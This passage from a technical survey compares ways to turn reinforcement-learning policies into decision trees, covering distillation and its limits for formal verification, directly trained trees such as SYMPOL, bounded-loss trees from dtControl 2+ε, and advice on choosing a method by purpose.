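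Such calculations took under three seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree. A network verification tool, run on a separately trained network, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

The cart-pole proofs hold only under narrow conditions. The researchers proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the pole's motion. They also wanted to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although the tree had earned a perfect return. The researchers then fitted a new tree to a controller from classical control theory and proved that this tree is stable close to the upright position, again using an approximation. Fitting a tree to a different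 controller is a sensible way to get a policy with a proof, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain the original network.

### Verifying a team of drones through trees

In June 2026, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* extended this approach to agents that send each other messages. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks for teams of simulated drones that look for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid, then fitted a tree to each drone's network. In the main experiment, with five drones, each tree had about 1,800 tests and agreed with its network in 97.9% of test states. Agreement was 78.2% before they added hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target.

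They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are, and checked 18 requirements. The model met 16, including all five safety requirements. For example, the calculated chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The model failed two performance requirements because the drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes instead of the required 50%, and divided up their roles too rarely.

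There are three systems here, and the evidence for each is different.

| System | Chance of a collision | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM model | 0.3% | Calculation |
| Trees | Not reported separately | The model approximates them |
| Networks | 0.2% | 10,000 simulated episodes |

The PRISM model differs from the trees in two ways. At each leaf, it sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, to allow for the leaf's errors. It also models collisions between two drones at a time and represents the other drones with statistics from recorded episodes. So even if the trees flew the drones, 0.3% would be an estimate and not a proven limit.

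The margin for error is also smaller than Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each pair's collision probability. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. This is above the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the total would still be well below it.

For the networks, the paper derives a worst-case bound. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of states and an episode lasts H steps, then

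network's collision probability ≤ tree's collision probability + H × ε.

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, or 420%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the bound is useless, as the paper acknowledges. For the bound to put the networks' collision probability under 1%, agreement would have to be about 99.997%.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks themselves. On each of the three safety requirements they list, the networks' results were slightly better than the model's, by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about the networks in the simulator, but the researchers could have collected it without any trees.

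### Training a tree directly

Copying a network into a tree can lose a lot of return, so some researchers train the tree on the task itself. This is hard to do with gradient descent because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no action, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by training soft trees, whose tests are gradual, and hardening them afterwards. Their hardening step keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test, which can change the policy. It would reduce the invented cart-pole agent's rule to testing whether the angle is above zero. At an angle of 4 and an angular velocity of −60, the soft tree most likely pushes left, but the hardened one pushes right. In the experiments, hardening lowered the average return from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole and from 97.9 to −88 on LunarLander.

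Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, changed the task instead. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task such as cart-pole.) Before each real action, the agent has only the range of possible values for every feature. It can then do one of two things:

- Check whether a feature is above some value. This narrows the feature's range and costs a small penalty.
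- Take a real action. This moves the environment on by one step and resets all the ranges.

A neural network makes these choices, but it receives only the ranges, not the features' actual values. The same check results therefore always lead to the same next check, as in a decision tree. To write out the tree, one starts with the full ranges, records the network's choice at each step, and follows both outcomes of every check until each path ends in a real action. The tree matches the network exactly, so it can replace the network. A second network receives the full state and helps with training, but it takes no part in choosing actions.

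This method has an advantage when the tree must be small. Topin and colleagues tested it on a three-lane road where one lane is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the other two contain potholes. The best possible return is 50, and staying in the safe lane earns about 45. VIPER's trees earned about 46.3, and the best version of this method earned 49.2. When a strict depth limit made the tree too shallow to avoid the potholes, this method used the safe lane, while VIPER kept copying an expert that steered around them and earned little. However, Marton and colleagues point out that the extra checks make the task harder to learn, which has restricted the method to very simple environments.

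SYMPOL (Marton et al., 2024) trains an ordinary tree from start to finish, with each test using a single feature. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature and tests the feature with the highest score. Every test gives a yes or no when the tree acts, but the algorithm treats the tests as gradual when it calculates how to adjust the scores and thresholds. A neural network estimates the value of states during training, but the finished tree doesn't need it.

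The next table compares average returns over 25 test episodes. The copied trees have a depth of up to 8.

| Task | Network | Tree copied from network | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 95 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
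| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

SYMPOL trains the readable tree directly, with no conversion step, so it avoids the large drops in score that copying caused on LunarLander and hardening caused on Pendulum. It also produced much smaller trees than copying, with about 50 nodes on average compared with 292. But it scored almost 300 points less than the network on LunarLander. A small tree that tests one feature at each node may be too simple for the task. Copying worked about as well as SYMPOL on Acrobot and MountainCar, so both are worth trying.

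Marton and colleagues also used a SYMPOL tree to find a fault. In a grid world called DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the goal and lava stay in the same place throughout training. The tree solved the task, but the tests at its nodes showed that it only followed the wall and avoided lava directly ahead. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree handled the changes. Networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have read the cause from their weights.

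### Trading a bounded loss for a smaller tree

Most of these methods offer no control over how much return the tree gives up. A tool from July 2026 does, provided that someone can supply a complete model of the environment. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, let the user choose a tolerance ε and build a tree for which

|V(tree) − V(best policy)| ≤ ε,

where V is the expected result from the starting state. If the aim is to reach a goal and ε is 0.01, the tree's chance of success is within one percentage point of the best possible. The procedure is:

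1. Calculate the best policy and its value.
2. List the good actions in each state, since a choice of several often allows a smaller tree.
3. Drop states in which the decision hardly matters. If the chance of success is 95.04% with the best decisions from there on and 95.00% with the worst, the difference is 0.0004, and a tolerance of 0.001 allows the tree to ignore that state.
4. Fit a tree to the remaining states, and stop splitting early where most of them agree on an action.
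5. Calculate the tree's value exactly. If it falls short by more than ε, go back to step 4 and stop later.
6. Replace tests with leaves, one at a time, as long as the value stays within the tolerance.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides downhill on 10% of its moves. A tree that reproduces the best policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21 nodes without loss, and allowing a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, along it to the right, and then down.

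Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states, and kept the smallest tree from 12 settings. With no tolerance, 15 of the trees had at most 15 nodes. With a tolerance of 0.01, that number rose to 30, including 18 with a single node. A single-node tree always gives the same action, and the system picks at random when that action isn't available. These trees show that most decisions in the task hardly matter, which would be hard to see in a large tree.

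The guarantee applies to the average result from the starting state. A tree can therefore make bad choices in rare but dangerous situations, so anyone who cares about these should include them in the requirements. The tool also starts from a calculated policy instead of a trained network, so its tree can replace a DQN but can't be used to explain one.

### Choosing by purpose

The evidence has to concern the system that will choose the actions, so the first step is to decide which system that will be.

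- Debugging: if the network will stay in use, fit a surrogate tree and treat its tests as suggestions. Change the suggested features in the network's input, see whether its actions change, and correct the network itself. Repairing the surrogate leaves the fault in place.
- Audit: before accepting an explanation of a network, ask for the results of serious attempts to replace it, including oblique trees and directly trained ones. If a readable tree performs about as well, audit that tree and require the operator to use it. Otherwise, audit the network through its own behaviour and through interventions, and use a surrogate only with its measured agreement.
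- Proof: for a tree that will act, prove the property for that exact tree, state which model of the environment the proof assumes, and repeat the proof after every edit. For a network that will act, verify the network directly or use an exact tree compiled from its weights. High agreement with a verified tree is not enough.
- Deployment: choose the largest loss of return that is acceptable before looking at any trees. With a complete model of the environment, dtControl 2+ε can build a tree within that limit. Without one, train some trees directly, copy others from a network, and compare their returns after all hardening and pruning, including from rare and dangerous starting states. If no tree stays within the limit, keep the network and monitor it while it runs.
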